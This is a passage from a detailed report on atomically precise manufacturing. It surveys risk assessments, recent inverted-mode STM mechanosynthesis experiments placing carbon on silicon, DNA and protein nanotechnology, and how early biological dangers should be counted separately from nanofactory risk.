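| Environment | Cheap solar power, carbon removal, cleaner factories | Easier strip mining and deforestation | Strongly positive |
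| Military | Nuclear disarmament | Well-armed rogue states and terrorists | Tentatively positive |
| Surveillance | Catching terrorists, citizens recording abuses of power | Oppression | Unclear |
| AI | Better monitoring of risky projects | Faster computers, leaving less time to make AI safe | Negative, perhaps large |
| Space | Lighter, cheaper spacecraft | None identified | Positive but not urgent |

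They leaned towards a positive overall effect, mainly because climate change is a large and well-established risk that APM might almost eliminate, and they considered the main harms more speculative. They also warned that the overall effect could be negative if terrorism or AI turned out to be a bigger risk than they assumed.

APM's environmental benefit has probably shrunk since 2018. The 2018 paper described solar power as not yet able to compete with fossil fuels in most of the world, but solar has since become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity without APM. Carbon removal is still expensive, so that part of the argument still holds.

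A positive total would not make APM safe, because the technology could improve life in most futures and still cause a catastrophe in a few. For the standalone risk, only benefits that make a catastrophe less likely matter, such as nuclear disarmament or better defences against terrorists.

### What early versions could do

All these scenarios assume a mature technology. Even a machine that places a billion atoms per second would be too slow to be dangerous. It would take about three minutes to build a cubic micrometre of diamond, roughly the size of a bacterium, and more than a million years to build a gram.

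In 2014, Phoenix thought a well-planned open project might reach the cubic-micrometre scale in five years, without self-copying machines. Such a device might make useful parts for sensors or computers. But someone would still have to build those parts into a weapon in an ordinary factory, at ordinary speed and cost, so early APM would add to military power much as other advances in materials and electronics do.

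The danger rises sharply once the machinery can make all its own parts from cheap feedstock. Phoenix expected engineers to first need nanoscale computers, assembly lines in place of single robot arms, and materials that are both strong and conductive enough. He thought the materials could cause an especially long delay.

### How much warning there would be

Because of those missing steps, most specialists expect years of visible progress before any danger. Phoenix expected a crude "proto-nanofactory" with no onboard computer to come first. People would then generally realise that the technology was feasible, and many more would join the field. Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought that someone watching closely was extremely unlikely to be surprised unless a government developed APM in secret, and they disagreed about how plausible that was. The interviews took place in 2014 and early 2015,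 before AI had done much to speed up molecular design.

Phoenix took the secret programme most seriously. He thought a government could finish one in as little as ten years, perhaps with no warning. He argued that it would not need leading physicists and chemists, so outsiders might not see them go quiet the way some did during the Manhattan Project. The government could also develop several components at once and design its products early, so that they were ready when the first factory worked.

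Ten years seems optimistic for a secret APM programme. When the Manhattan Project began, physicists had already split uranium atoms and published the results. An APM programme would still have to find a set of reactions that can build a factory, and secrecy would cut it off from much of the outside criticism and help that this research needs. Such a programme can't be ruled out, though, and it would be the most dangerous way for APM to arrive, because it would give one government a large lead that its rivals didn't know about. GiveWell records that Phoenix had changed his mind on this point and now preferred open, gradual development by academics and hobbyists.

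Even with an open programme, governments might have little warning of the final stage, when factories could copy themselves. They would therefore need to agree on controls while the machines were still too slow to hurt anyone.

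## What experiments with scanning probes have achieved

Researchers have tried two routes towards APM in the laboratory. The soft path starts with proteins, DNA and similar molecules that assemble themselves in water. The hard path uses scanning probes and stiff materials in a vacuum, so it is closer to the machinery described in *Nanosystems*. For decades, researchers on the hard path could drag atoms across a surface and knock them off it, but nobody could use mechanical force to add carbon at chosen places and then build on it. One company reported doing this in 2026.

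### Moving atoms and stripping hydrogen

The main instrument is the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which holds a sharp metal tip within about a nanometre of a surface and applies a voltage between them. Electrons tunnel across the gap, and the current falls steeply as the gap widens. The microscope maps the surface by moving the tip back and forth and recording how far the tip has to rise or fall to keep the current steady.

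In 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used an STM to drag 35 xenon atoms across cold nickel and spell out the company's name. Nobody had positioned single atoms before. But xenon hardly ever forms chemical bonds, and these atoms were only resting on the metal. Building something solid means making and breaking covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons.

Researchers next turned to silicon. Atoms at a clean silicon surface have unused bonds, called dangling bonds, which a layer of hydrogen can tie up. In the 1990s, researchers found that electrons from an STM tip could knock hydrogen atoms off at chosen places. If they then let in a suitable gas, its molecules reacted only at the bare spots. Researchers have used this method, called hydrogen lithography, to make transistors that depend on a single phosphorus atom, quantum logic gates and small quantum simulators. Zyvex Labs,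 a Texas company, sells a microscope designed for it.

Durand, in *A Mechanosynthesis Platform for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, calls hydrogen lithography robust and repeatable, and describes the controlled addition of atoms as the field's remaining challenge. Durand is engineering director of CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company trying to solve that problem, and so has an interest in saying this. But hydrogen lithography does have limits. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* that the gas molecules hit the surface in random orientations, and that atomically precise placement works for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic. The tip determines where a reaction can happen, but it doesn't carry the reactants there. The finished devices contain a few well-placed atoms inside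 a piece of ordinary silicon.

A few groups used only mechanical force. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses forces instead of current, against a silicon surface. They removed a chosen silicon atom and put an atom back into a vacancy without applying a voltage. In 2017, Taleana Huff and colleagues in Canada mechanically bonded single hydrogen atoms to silicon. These experiments showed that force alone could make and break a covalent bond, but they did not provide a way to build anything larger.

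### The attempt on diamond

To build with diamond, Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators designed a tool in the early 2000s that would place carbon atoms on a diamond surface two at a time. Each pair of carbon atoms would be attached to two germanium atoms at the end of a small diamond-like cage. Germanium holds carbon less tightly than other carbon atoms do.

In simulations, the carbon pair bonded to the diamond easily, but it was harder to withdraw the tool without taking the pair with it. In an early set of runs, the germanium tool left the carbon behind only once in five tries, and a silicon version never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. Only an experiment could show which simulation was right.

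Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist who doubted that APM would work with a wide range of materials, agreed to try. He won a five-year British government grant of £1.53 million, and the work began in October 2008. According to Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface (video)*, the official announcement listed Freitas and Merkle's institute among the project's partners.

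Moriarty's team gave up on diamond after about ten months. They had a few blurry images of the surface and had not got as far as placing carbon on it. Without clear images, they could not have told whether a reaction had worked. Silicon is easier to work with. A current heats it to about 1,200°C, and it cools into wide, flat terraces. If the tip loses its shape, a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface usually restores it. Good diamond surfaces take far more work to prepare. Diamond is also so hard that a damaged tip has to be moved to a separate metal sample for repair and then brought back, which is slow.

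The team did better on silicon, whose surface atoms pair up into tilted "dimers". The researchers could flip a dimer's tilt by pushing it with a tip, which made it a mechanical switch but did not build anything. In January 2015, Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues, in *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, asked the same funder to support a more ambitious goal, building a three-dimensional nanoparticle one atom at a time. They called this goal exceptionally challenging.

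In 2023, a computational physicist who had reviewed diamond mechanosynthesis called it fairly dead, though he allowed that a new technique might revive it. He had found hardly any work on the subject after 2013. His verdict was reasonable and may still be right for diamond itself, but mechanosynthesis with carbon has revived on silicon.

### How inverted-mode microscopy works

An ordinary STM tip is a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly which atoms are at its end. CBN therefore swapped the roles of tip and surface, in a method it calls inverted-mode STM.

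The moving part is a silicon chip, 3 millimetres across, with a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall etched into it. Heating the chip at 1,200°C for five minutes blunts the pyramid's point into a clean, atomically flat terrace tens of nanometres wide, which serves as the building site. Tall molecules, scattered sparsely on a flat piece of silicon opposite the terrace, serve as the tools.

Each molecule has a rigid cage at its centre, like the smallest possible piece of diamond but with a germanium atom at one corner. Three legs ending in oxygen anchor the cage to the silicon. A pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium, and an iodine atom caps the pair so that it doesn't react too early.

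When the blunt chip passes over an upright molecule, the current flows through that molecule. The molecule acts as a sharp tip, and the resulting image shows the chip. Moving to another molecule is like changing tips, except that the new tip can image the same spot immediately.

An operation goes like this:

1. The researchers image the chip with one molecule and choose a target on it.
2. Away from the target, they raise the voltage until the iodine comes off. This leaves a carbon atom with an unused bond, which is very reactive. The image changes in height and sharpness when the cap is lost, and ultraviolet light, which is known to break carbon–iodine bonds, produces the same change.
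3. They line up the molecule with the target, set the voltage to zero and turn off the feedback that normally controls the gap.
4. They bring the two sides together, pull them apart and take another image. If nothing has changed, they try again 50 picometres deeper. A picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre, so each step is about a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond in diamond.
5. At some depth, a bond forms between the molecule and the chip. As the two sides separate, another bond has to break, and the chip gains or loses atoms depending on which one it is.
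6. They check the site with a fresh molecule that still has its iodine cap.

This is mechanosynthesis because the voltage is set to zero, so the tip's motion breaks the bond instead of the electrons used in hydrogen lithography.

### Removing hydrogen

In December 2025, Barrera and colleagues reported using this method to pull single hydrogen atoms off a silicon chip at 4.4 kelvin, a few degrees above absolute zero. They calculated that an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer when the two sides are far apart, and that the barrier shrinks and eventually disappears as they approach. At 4.4 kelvin, the full barrier is about 3,000 times the typical thermal energy, so heat could not have carried the hydrogen across.

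The molecule removed one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. In the other trial the tool apparently broke, and the next push went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area. The researchers had to coat the chip again.

Accuracy was lower than that success rate suggests, because only 20 of the 27 hydrogen atoms removed were the ones the researchers had aimed at. When they then tried to remove a second atom next to the first, each of the 24 attempts removed one atom, and 21 left the intended pair of bare sites.

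Slow drift in the scanner and bending of the molecule as it approaches are more likely causes of the misses than heat. The team has to correct for the drift from one image to the next. By the formula for thermal noise, heat shakes a part only about an eighth as far at 4.4 kelvin as at room temperature. A dangling bond can also hop to the neighbouring atom after the reaction. Engineers can work on drift and bending, but any design that depends on dangling bonds staying in place will have to deal with hopping.

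### Placing carbon

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported the more important result in May 2026 in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They used the same kind of molecule to add carbon to the chip instead of removing hydrogen.

First they used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, one on each side of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. The carbon placement itself was not electrical. They pushed the uncapped molecule towards the gap between the two bare sites.

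In the simulations, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the molecule pulls away, it strains the germanium–carbon bond, the new carbon–silicon bond, and the bonds that hold the silicon atom in the chip. If the germanium–carbon bond breaks first, the carbon pair stays behind, tips over and bonds to the second bare site, forming a bridge across the trough.

Calculations could not have established in advance that this would work. The calculated strengths of the germanium–carbon and carbon–silicon bonds are 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts, a difference of about 1%, and the carbon–silicon bond, which needs to survive, is the weaker one. Yet the germanium–carbon bond was nearly always the one that broke. This is good news for the method but a warning about designing tools by computer alone, because the outcome of a reaction can depend on differences smaller than the calculations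 can reliably resolve.

Cowie and colleagues then put a second pair beside the first and lengthened each in turn into a chain of four carbon atoms by pushing a fresh molecule against it.

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Lengthen one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
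| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

At these rates, a run of all four steps would succeed about 70% of the time. The last step seems to be the hardest, perhaps because the incoming carbon can bond to the neighboring finished chain. Its true success rate is uncertain, though, because there were only 32 trials. Across all four steps, the most common identified mistake was accidentally pulling a hydrogen atom off the chip, which happened in 9 of 351 attempts.

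The largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms, placed as nine separate pairs that were bonded to the silicon but not to one another. The longest chain of carbon atoms bonded together had four. In 2019, chemists at IBM and Oxford had already made a bonded ring of 18 carbon atoms by using an STM tip to strip unwanted groups off a larger molecule. They had made that molecule by ordinary chemistry, so the ring's carbon atoms were already in place, whereas CBN's researchers brought in the carbon from outside and chose where each pair went.

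The conference abstract *Additive mechanosynthesis of carbon dimers through selective hydrogen depassivation of the Si(100)* (Cowie and Inayeh, 2026) describes its result as the first controlled, repeatable example of additive mechanosynthesis. That claim is a little broad, given the earlier work with single silicon and hydrogen atoms, but it holds for carbon. The second carbon–carbon step is the more novel achievement, and it matters because a factory would have to keep adding to what it had already built.

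The team identified its products mainly by comparing images with simulations. The evidence is good for the single pairs, which match the predicted shape and symmetry, as well as a structure that other CBN researchers made from acetylene gas. It is slightly weaker for the four-carbon chains, because nobody had reported that structure before and the simulated image has a dark line that the real one lacks. The researchers attribute the missing line to limited resolution.

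### A tool that removes silicon

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating. The same molecule was much less reliable there, leaving its carbon on the chip in 107 of 197 attempts (54%) and often pulling out a silicon atom instead. Even when the carbon stayed, it could settle in any of three arrangements. The researchers could rarely plan more than about five operations in a row.

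The gap between 54% and 93% comes largely from the surface where the carbon is placed. A hydrogen coating with two bare spots gives the carbon only one good place to go, whereas bare silicon offers many. Smalley had objected that a robot arm controls too few of the dimensions that decide how a reaction goes. CBN's arm controls only three, and in these experiments it controlled only one of them during the reaction itself. The molecule's shape and the surface preparation control much of the rest, as Drexler had expected.

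Blue and colleagues then designed a second molecule to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which binds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and never left its carbon behind. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size.

The researchers also made a simple repair. When one operation knocked a second silicon atom loose and left it on the surface, they found the atom in the image and picked it up with another molecule.

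Working at 77 kelvin is useful because liquid nitrogen boils at that temperature and is far cheaper than liquid helium. Building with carbon hasn't yet moved to 77 kelvin, and Cowie and colleagues did it at 4 kelvin. Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be a few per cent.

### More reactions, but one laboratory

CBN's list of reactions is growing. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by one of the company's researchers, describes an earlier molecule designed to supply one carbon atom with two hydrogens attached, which is nearly the smallest useful building block for carbon structures. *Additive Mechanosynthesis of C2H Moieties on Si(100):H Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Rohe, June 2026) reports placing carbon pairs that carry one or two hydrogen atoms.

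Unlike a bare carbon pair, a pair with one hydrogen has two different ends, so its orientation matters. Rohe's team could make several products by changing the pattern of bare sites, the aim and the path of the approach. The products are too small and too few for most methods of chemical analysis, so the team worked out what they were by turning one into another with further reactions and checking that the results made sense.

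These reactions weaken Smalley's "very, very short list" objection but don't refute it. The list now includes removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding carbon to silicon, adding carbon to carbon, and adding carbon with hydrogen attached, all on one kind of silicon surface.

All these inverted-mode results come from CBN. Blue and colleagues all work or have worked there, and the company has filed patents on the method. It treats the underlying data as its intellectual property but will consider requests for it from academics. This is no reason to suspect the results, which include failures and awkward details. For instance, Barrera and colleagues say that only some of the molecules give good images of a hydrogen-coated chip and that they don't know why. But other laboratories would need CBN's custom molecules and probe chips to repeat the work, so confirmation may be slow.

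Few outsiders have commented on the experiments. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics publication, argues that they give substantial support to Drexler's side of the debate with Smalley, and lists independent replication among the open questions. Cryonics supporters are not neutral, since they hope that nanomachines will one day repair frozen bodies, but the article is careful to acknowledge how little CBN has built so far. Posch's (2026) *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, a short notice on an electronics site, calls the work a step towards the matter compilers of science fiction but does not assess it technically.

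Biostasis is right about the central point, that mechanical control of carbon bonding works, at least in these conditions. CBN's tool let go of what it held in the right place more than nine times in ten, though Smalley had said that a tool made of atoms would be too sticky to let go. Anyone who doubted APM because they thought such control was impossible should now think APM more likely to be possible.

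### The distance to a factory

A yield of 93% is excellent for a new reaction but very poor for a factory. If each step succeeds 93% of the time and nobody fixes the failures, the chance that a whole sequence succeeds is 0.93 multiplied by itself once for each step:

- 9 steps, as in the 18-atom X: 52%
- 100 steps: 0.07%, or about one in 1,400

The minimal system from *Nanosystems* tolerates roughly one error in 10⁸ operations. CBN's error rate for placing carbon is about seven million times higher. Just demonstrating that the tolerated rate had been reached would take hundreds of millions of trials.

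If the researchers could detect and undo every failure, however, a 93% yield would mean only about 8% more attempts. Inverted-mode STM is well suited to finding errors because it produces an image after every attempt. Fixing them is harder, though CBN has shown that it can pick up a stray silicon atom and move a misplaced dangling bond to the neighbouring site. A misplaced carbon pair would be more difficult to fix because strong bonds hold it at both ends.

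Checking every step also takes time. The CBN papers report yields but not speeds, though the speed can be roughly estimated from the procedure. In the hydrogen experiment that Barrera and colleagues describe in detail, the first approach was 200 picometres deep and the reaction happened at 350, which means four approaches with an image after each. With the images taken before and after, one operation requires about seven images. If each image takes a minute, which is a guess, one operation takes about seven minutes.

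At seven minutes per carbon pair, one microscope working without a break or a mistake would need about 130 years to place the minimal system's 20 million atoms. The devices in *Nanosystems* would each perform more than a million operations per second, about 400 million times the microscope's rate. Even if the guess about imaging time is wrong by a factor of ten, the microscope would still be millions of times slower than those devices.

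Much of this delay is avoidable. Once a reaction is well understood, the researchers could go straight to the right depth and take fewer images. Software could also run the microscope, and AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that manipulates single molecules. But even a microscope running a thousand times faster would still be hundreds of thousands of times too slow, so a factory would need different machinery and a huge number of tools working at once.

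Nobody has shown parallel operation. The chip faces many molecules, but the researchers line up only one at a time with a target. CBN has etched arrays of silicon points a few micrometres apart to test its heating method, which suggests that making many probes is feasible. Running them together would be harder, because each would need its own fine position control, and a tilt of even one degree between the two surfaces can put the top terrace out of a molecule's reach.

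Each tool molecule also delivers its two carbon atoms only once, and then the chip moves on to a fresh molecule. A nanofactory would have to reload its tools.

The carbon structures CBN has built so far are pairs or short chains lying across a silicon surface, in which each carbon atom has two neighbours, whereas each atom in diamond has four, in a rigid three-dimensional network. Cowie and colleagues hope to build three-dimensional carbon structures on silicon, and their four-carbon chains are a start, but gears and bearings need solid blocks. Building those blocks on diamond would also run into the problems that stopped Moriarty.

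Room temperature would be even harder, because the tools would shake more, and dangling bonds and loose atoms would move around more easily. A factory could in principle run cold, but cooling would add to its cost, and having to stay cold would limit how fast it could work.

Self-copying, the ability that makes APM dangerous, is the furthest away. Chemists make CBN's molecules in ordinary flasks, and the microscope that uses them is a room-sized assembly of vacuum chambers, pumps and liquid helium. Mechanosynthesis has not produced any working part of that microscope. Visible progress toward dangerous APM would probably start with reloadable tools and small three-dimensional solids, followed by moving parts. CBN had reported none of these by mid-2026.

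## What experiments with proteins and DNA have achieved

The soft path to atomically precise manufacturing starts from proteins and DNA because the ribosome, a soft machine, already follows instructions to make an atomically precise product. These molecules assemble themselves in water by the trillion, whereas scanning probes place one small group of atoms at a time. But proteins and DNA are floppy, and heat constantly shakes them, while scanning probes work on stiff materials.

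Drexler sees a gradient from soft to hard technology. At the soft end, a structure is difficult to design but fairly easy to make, because chemists can synthesise long molecules to order and let them fold. At the hard end, design is simple, but nobody can make the parts. He wants to start at the soft end and use each generation of machines to build a more capable one. Open Philanthropy found that Richard Jones and the neurotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone also considered the soft path more promising, while Philip Moriarty preferred the hard one.

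### A printer that works in water

The first machine in Drexler's plan is a 3D printer that assembles itself from biological molecules. As he described it in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), stepper motors would move its working head along three axes, about a nanometre per step, in response to external light signals. An operator could move the head a chosen number of steps in any direction, a kind of control that the motor proteins that carry cargo around a cell don't offer.

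Protective chemical groups would cover the reactive sites on the workpiece, and the head would remove the group from one site at a time. Building blocks drifting in the water would then bind only at the exposed site, so the head would not have to pick them up and put them in place. Hydrogen lithography works in much the same way.

Nanometre accuracy is good enough for placing a protein, which is typically several nanometres across, but not for choosing between neighbouring atoms. By the thermal noise formula, an arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre, a hundredth of the figure used earlier for a stiff arm, would shake by about 0.2 nanometres at room temperature. That is more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Drexler accepts this limit, so his first printer would join fairly large, ready-made blocks. The atomic precision would have to come from the blocks and the way they lock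 together.

### How large and how exact DNA structures are

DNA is the easiest of these materials to design with, because its strands pair by simple rules. In DNA origami, a method introduced in 2006, researchers mix one long "scaffold" strand with a couple of hundred short "staple" strands. Each staple pairs with separate stretches of the scaffold and pulls them together, folding the scaffold into the planned shape.

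The conventional scaffold has 7,249 nucleotides, the units of a DNA strand. *Bioproduction of ∼10 knt single-stranded DNA for constructing large DNA origami structures* (2026) describes one with 10,563, which folds into a triangle with 148-nanometre edges.

Researchers make much larger structures by joining many origami pieces. *A computational framework for designing micron-scale crisscross DNA megastructures* (2026) covers micrometre-scale structures with more than a thousand different pieces and over a million nucleotides. At roughly 30 atoms per nucleotide, that is at least 30 million atoms, more than the 20 million in the minimal system from *Nanosystems*. Making many different pieces is also getting easier. *Fully addressable designer superstructures assembled from one single modular DNA origami* (Weck and Heuer-Jungemann, 2025) presents a single modular design that yields over 50,000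 different pieces.

The soft path can already produce objects with enough atoms, but its control over where things go is much coarser than atomic precision. A typical flat DNA origami has about 200 places where researchers can attach something, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024). That is one place every six or seven nanometres, over 40 times the length of a carbon–carbon bond.

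In 2016, Jonas Funke and Hendrik Dietz in Munich built a DNA hinge that set the average distance between two molecules in steps as small as 0.04 nanometres. But the distance also fluctuated by about half a nanometre either way, more than ten times the smallest step.

Many copies also have missing pieces. In 2018, Maximilian Strauss and colleagues measured how often each staple of an origami was in place, and found rates from 48% at the edges to 95% in the centre. Even if each of 200 staples independently had a 95% chance of being in place, only about one copy in 28,000 would be complete. An origami with a few gaps still works as a drug carrier or a sensor, but a machine that needs every part would not work.

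Producing DNA origami quickly and at high yield remains a significant challenge, according to *Unraveling the Folding Dynamics of DNA Origami Structures* (2025). One source of trouble is strands that bind where they shouldn't, which Shirt-Ediss, Torelli and colleagues (2026) try to reduce in *Optimising DNA origami assembly by reducing off-target interactions*.

### Arms and motors

DNA carries an electric charge, so Enzo Kopperger and colleagues could use an electric field to drive a DNA arm on an origami platform. *Dynamic DNA Nanomachines for Biosensing and Drug Delivery* (2026) reports that the arm switched position within milliseconds, moved cargo and pulled paired DNA strands apart. A newer version has a joint that stores energy like a wound spring, latches, and releases when triggered.

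These arms are fast by the standards of soft machinery, and a field moves every arm in the sample at once, which would suit a factory making many copies of one product. But pulling DNA strands apart breaks only the weak bonds between them, not covalent bonds. And an arm that sweeps around a flat platform is far less capable than a head that moves by counted steps in three dimensions.

Chemists have also made single-molecule motors, which are far smaller than any DNA arm. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on such motors, which rotate when light shines on them. *Omega Nucleic Acids (ΩNA), Ultimate Nucleic Acids for Future Technology* (2026) recommends combining artificial molecular machines with DNA structures, with DNA as the framework and light, heat or chemical fuel driving the movement. Drexler's light-controlled steppers would need something similar, plus a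 way to count the steps.

### Machines that make molecules in a programmed order

A few artificial machines already do what the ribosome does, though slowly and only for very short products. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Britain threaded a molecular ring onto an axle that carried three amino acids. The first amino acid blocked the ring's way until a reactive arm on the ring picked it up. The ring then slid to the second, added it to the first, and did the same with the third before coming off the end with the short chain attached. Each bond took hours to form, whereas a ribosome can form more than ten in a second. The order of the amino acids on the axle determined their order in the chain, so a different product required a different axle.

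Researchers at Oxford and their collaborators made the program easier to change. Their 2016 machine consisted of DNA strands that bound to one another in a set sequence, and each step brought two building blocks close enough to form a covalent bond. Changing the instruction strands changed the order of the blocks in the product. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a designed DNA device that builds covalent products to specification. However, its products were short chains, and it could not move blocks to chosen points in space.

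Making molecular machines is laborious. In *A programmable modular robot for the synthesis of molecular machines* (2025), Rauschen, Ayme and colleagues automated the production of rotaxanes, molecules in which a ring sits on an axle. The four-step synthesis took an average of 800 basic operations over 60 hours and yielded only enough product for analysis. The robot is ordinary laboratory equipment that pumps liquids between vessels. It can speed up research on molecular machines, but the rotaxanes it makes don't make anything.

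Spiroligomers address another weakness of proteins, their floppiness. The American chemist Christian Schafmeister developed these molecules from building blocks that join to each neighbour by two bonds instead of one. The two bonds form a rigid ring, which stops the blocks from rotating as they could around a single bond. Chemists can therefore set the molecule's shape by choosing the blocks and their order, without having to predict any folding. Spiroligomers could serve as stiff tools or frames in a soft machine, but the known ones are small, and chemists have to add the blocks one at a time.

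### Proteins designed with AI

Drexler's 1981 plan depended on designing proteins, and for decades that was its main obstacle. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function depends on the shape the chain folds into. Researchers could write down any sequence but could rarely predict how it would fold.

AI has largely removed this obstacle. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, often to within about the width of an atom. Generative programs such as RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory in Seattle, do the reverse and help design a protein with required features. RFdiffusion starts from a random cloud of positions and adjusts it step by step until it looks like the backbone of a plausible protein with those features. A second program then picks a sequence that should fold into that backbone, and researchers make the protein in bacteria to test whether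 it does.

In 2025, Baker's group reported enzymes designed this way that split ester bonds. Splitting one takes several steps, and the protein has to hold the right chemical groups in place at each step. The best designs were about as efficient as an average natural enzyme, although the test molecule was easy to split. The laboratories in Seattle have also designed hollow protein cages. The largest has 960 subunits and is 96 nanometres across. A design from 2022 was an axle inside a ring. Microscope images showed the two parts in several positions relative to each other, as intended, but they had no motor.

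Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024) that these methods have reopened the path he proposed in 1981. He is right about the first step, but he also writes that the chain of developments "remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices. AlphaFold and RFdiffusion help with proteins because they were trained on a huge archive of natural ones, and nobody has a comparable archive of working nanomachines made of stiffer materials.

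### What is still missing

A designed enzyme positions reactive molecules precisely, but it makes only one kind of change to one kind of molecule. The ribosome and the Oxford machine can follow different programs, but they make only chains. DNA arms can move things, but they don't form covalent bonds at the places they reach. Drexler's printer would have to combine all three abilities, and nobody appears to have built a protein or DNA device that does.

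Snodin wrote in 2022 that researchers had not yet shown positional assembly with protein structures, which might be the first step on the soft path. Protein design has since produced new parts, but not a machine that places them. In 2023, the Foresight Institute brought researchers and funders together to work on reprogrammable tools that could form individually specified bonds at scale. The group shortlisted several proposals for what to build, including a molecular 3D printer, a "molecular breadboard" and a combination of self-assembly with mechanical positioning.

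Progress has been slow partly because most of the field isn't trying to build a factory. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) lists biosensors, drug delivery and optical electronics among the field's aims. A drug carrier has to survive in the body and release its contents at the right moment, but it doesn't have to build anything. A well-funded printer project might therefore go faster than the record suggests. A convincing first result would be a device that attaches different blocks at chosen points in three dimensions, makes covalent bonds, and then builds a second object from new instructions.

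### Whether soft machines can lead to hard ones

A working printer would still make soft objects in water. The technology would have to progress to stiff, fast machinery to become dangerous in the way the scenario studies describe.

Jones doubts that soft machines, such as those made from proteins and DNA, can lead to the hard machines of a nanofactory. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he objected that the two kinds of machine require incompatible environments and design philosophies. Soft machines depend on water and thermal motion, which a nanofactory would have to keep out or suppress, so making a soft machine work better might bring it no closer to being a hard one.

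In his reply in Jones's *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, Drexler wrote that artificial machines could end up as far from the biological model as a jet aircraft is from a bird. Both agreed that soft, biology-like work should come first. Jones said that experiments would settle the rest, and that he suspected the outcome would surprise them both.

The jet is a good reason to think biology's methods aren't the only ones, but it doesn't show how to get from them to others, because engineers didn't develop jets by improving birds. A stronger argument for Drexler's position is that a tool needn't resemble what it makes. Diatoms, which are soft, wet, single-celled algae, grow shells of glass, and researchers can strengthen DNA origami by coating it with silica. But neither the shells nor the coating is atomically precise, because nothing controls where each atom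 goes.

A more promising idea is to fold a chain into shape and then add bonds across it to make it rigid. This would keep the precision of the original chain, and the result could be a stiffer tool for the next round. Chris Phoenix, in a comment under Jones's *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, lists this among the methods for which *Nanosystems* laid the groundwork.

In the later stages, Drexler would have machinery gradually take over the jobs that water does, but he told Open Philanthropy that he had not written extensively about this transition. The Foresight Institute helped produce a roadmap for the field in 2007. About seven years later, its *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* acknowledged that nobody had published a detailed path from DNA nanotechnology to making and breaking covalent bonds with atomic precision, let alone to a nanofactory.

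Jones's *The slow road to digital matter* (2025) returns to the argument after twenty years. He sees little progress on his six challenges, and points out that the approaches that reached laboratory demonstrations, DNA nanotechnology and molecular motors, both drew on how biology works at that scale. That record supports his view of which machines are easier to build, but it is weaker evidence that the transition is impossible, because hardly anyone has attempted it.

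### Why the early dangers are biological

Work with proteins and DNA could produce something dangerous long before it produced a nanofactory. A toxin only has to fold and bind to its target. A virus or bacterium already copies itself, so someone who modifies one doesn't have to invent self-replication. Neither a toxin nor a modified pathogen requires a printer, a stepper motor or stiff materials.

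In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that existing AI tools could redesign known toxins and other dangerous proteins so that the screening software used by DNA-synthesis companies missed many of them. The team worked only on computers and helped write a software fix before publishing. The defences against such misuse are biosecurity measures: screening DNA orders, controlling access to dangerous design tools, watching for outbreaks and developing vaccines.

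Drexler expected early biomolecular printers to matter less than synthetic biology. He thought they might make packages that enter a cell, read its RNA and alter its behaviour without changing its genes. Such packages could be misused, but mostly for things biotechnology may be able to do anyway.

Anyone adding up the risks of catastrophe should therefore count these dangers once, under biology. Suppose someone puts the risk from engineered biology at 2%, half of it from AI-designed proteins and organisms, and then puts the risk from nanotechnology at 1.5%, of which 1 percentage point is that same half. Adding the two gives 3.5%, when the correct total is 2.5%, and the part that depends on APM is only 0.5%. (The numbers are invented.)

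A harm, even one caused by a pathogen, counts towards the standalone risk of APM only if it could not happen without a nanofactory. A pathogen designed with AI and grown in an ordinary laboratory therefore belongs under biology. The same distinction applies to news of progress. A better program for designing proteins can raise the biological risk within months, but it raises the risk from APM only if someone can build the remaining generations of machines.

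## How far AI could speed the research

AI helps much more with some kinds of APM research than with others. It largely solved protein design in a few years, after the problem had held up the soft path for decades, and many people now expect AI to solve the rest of APM just as quickly. But researchers also have to simulate how the parts they design will behave, run experiments on real ones, and build the equipment for those experiments.

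### Design and simulation

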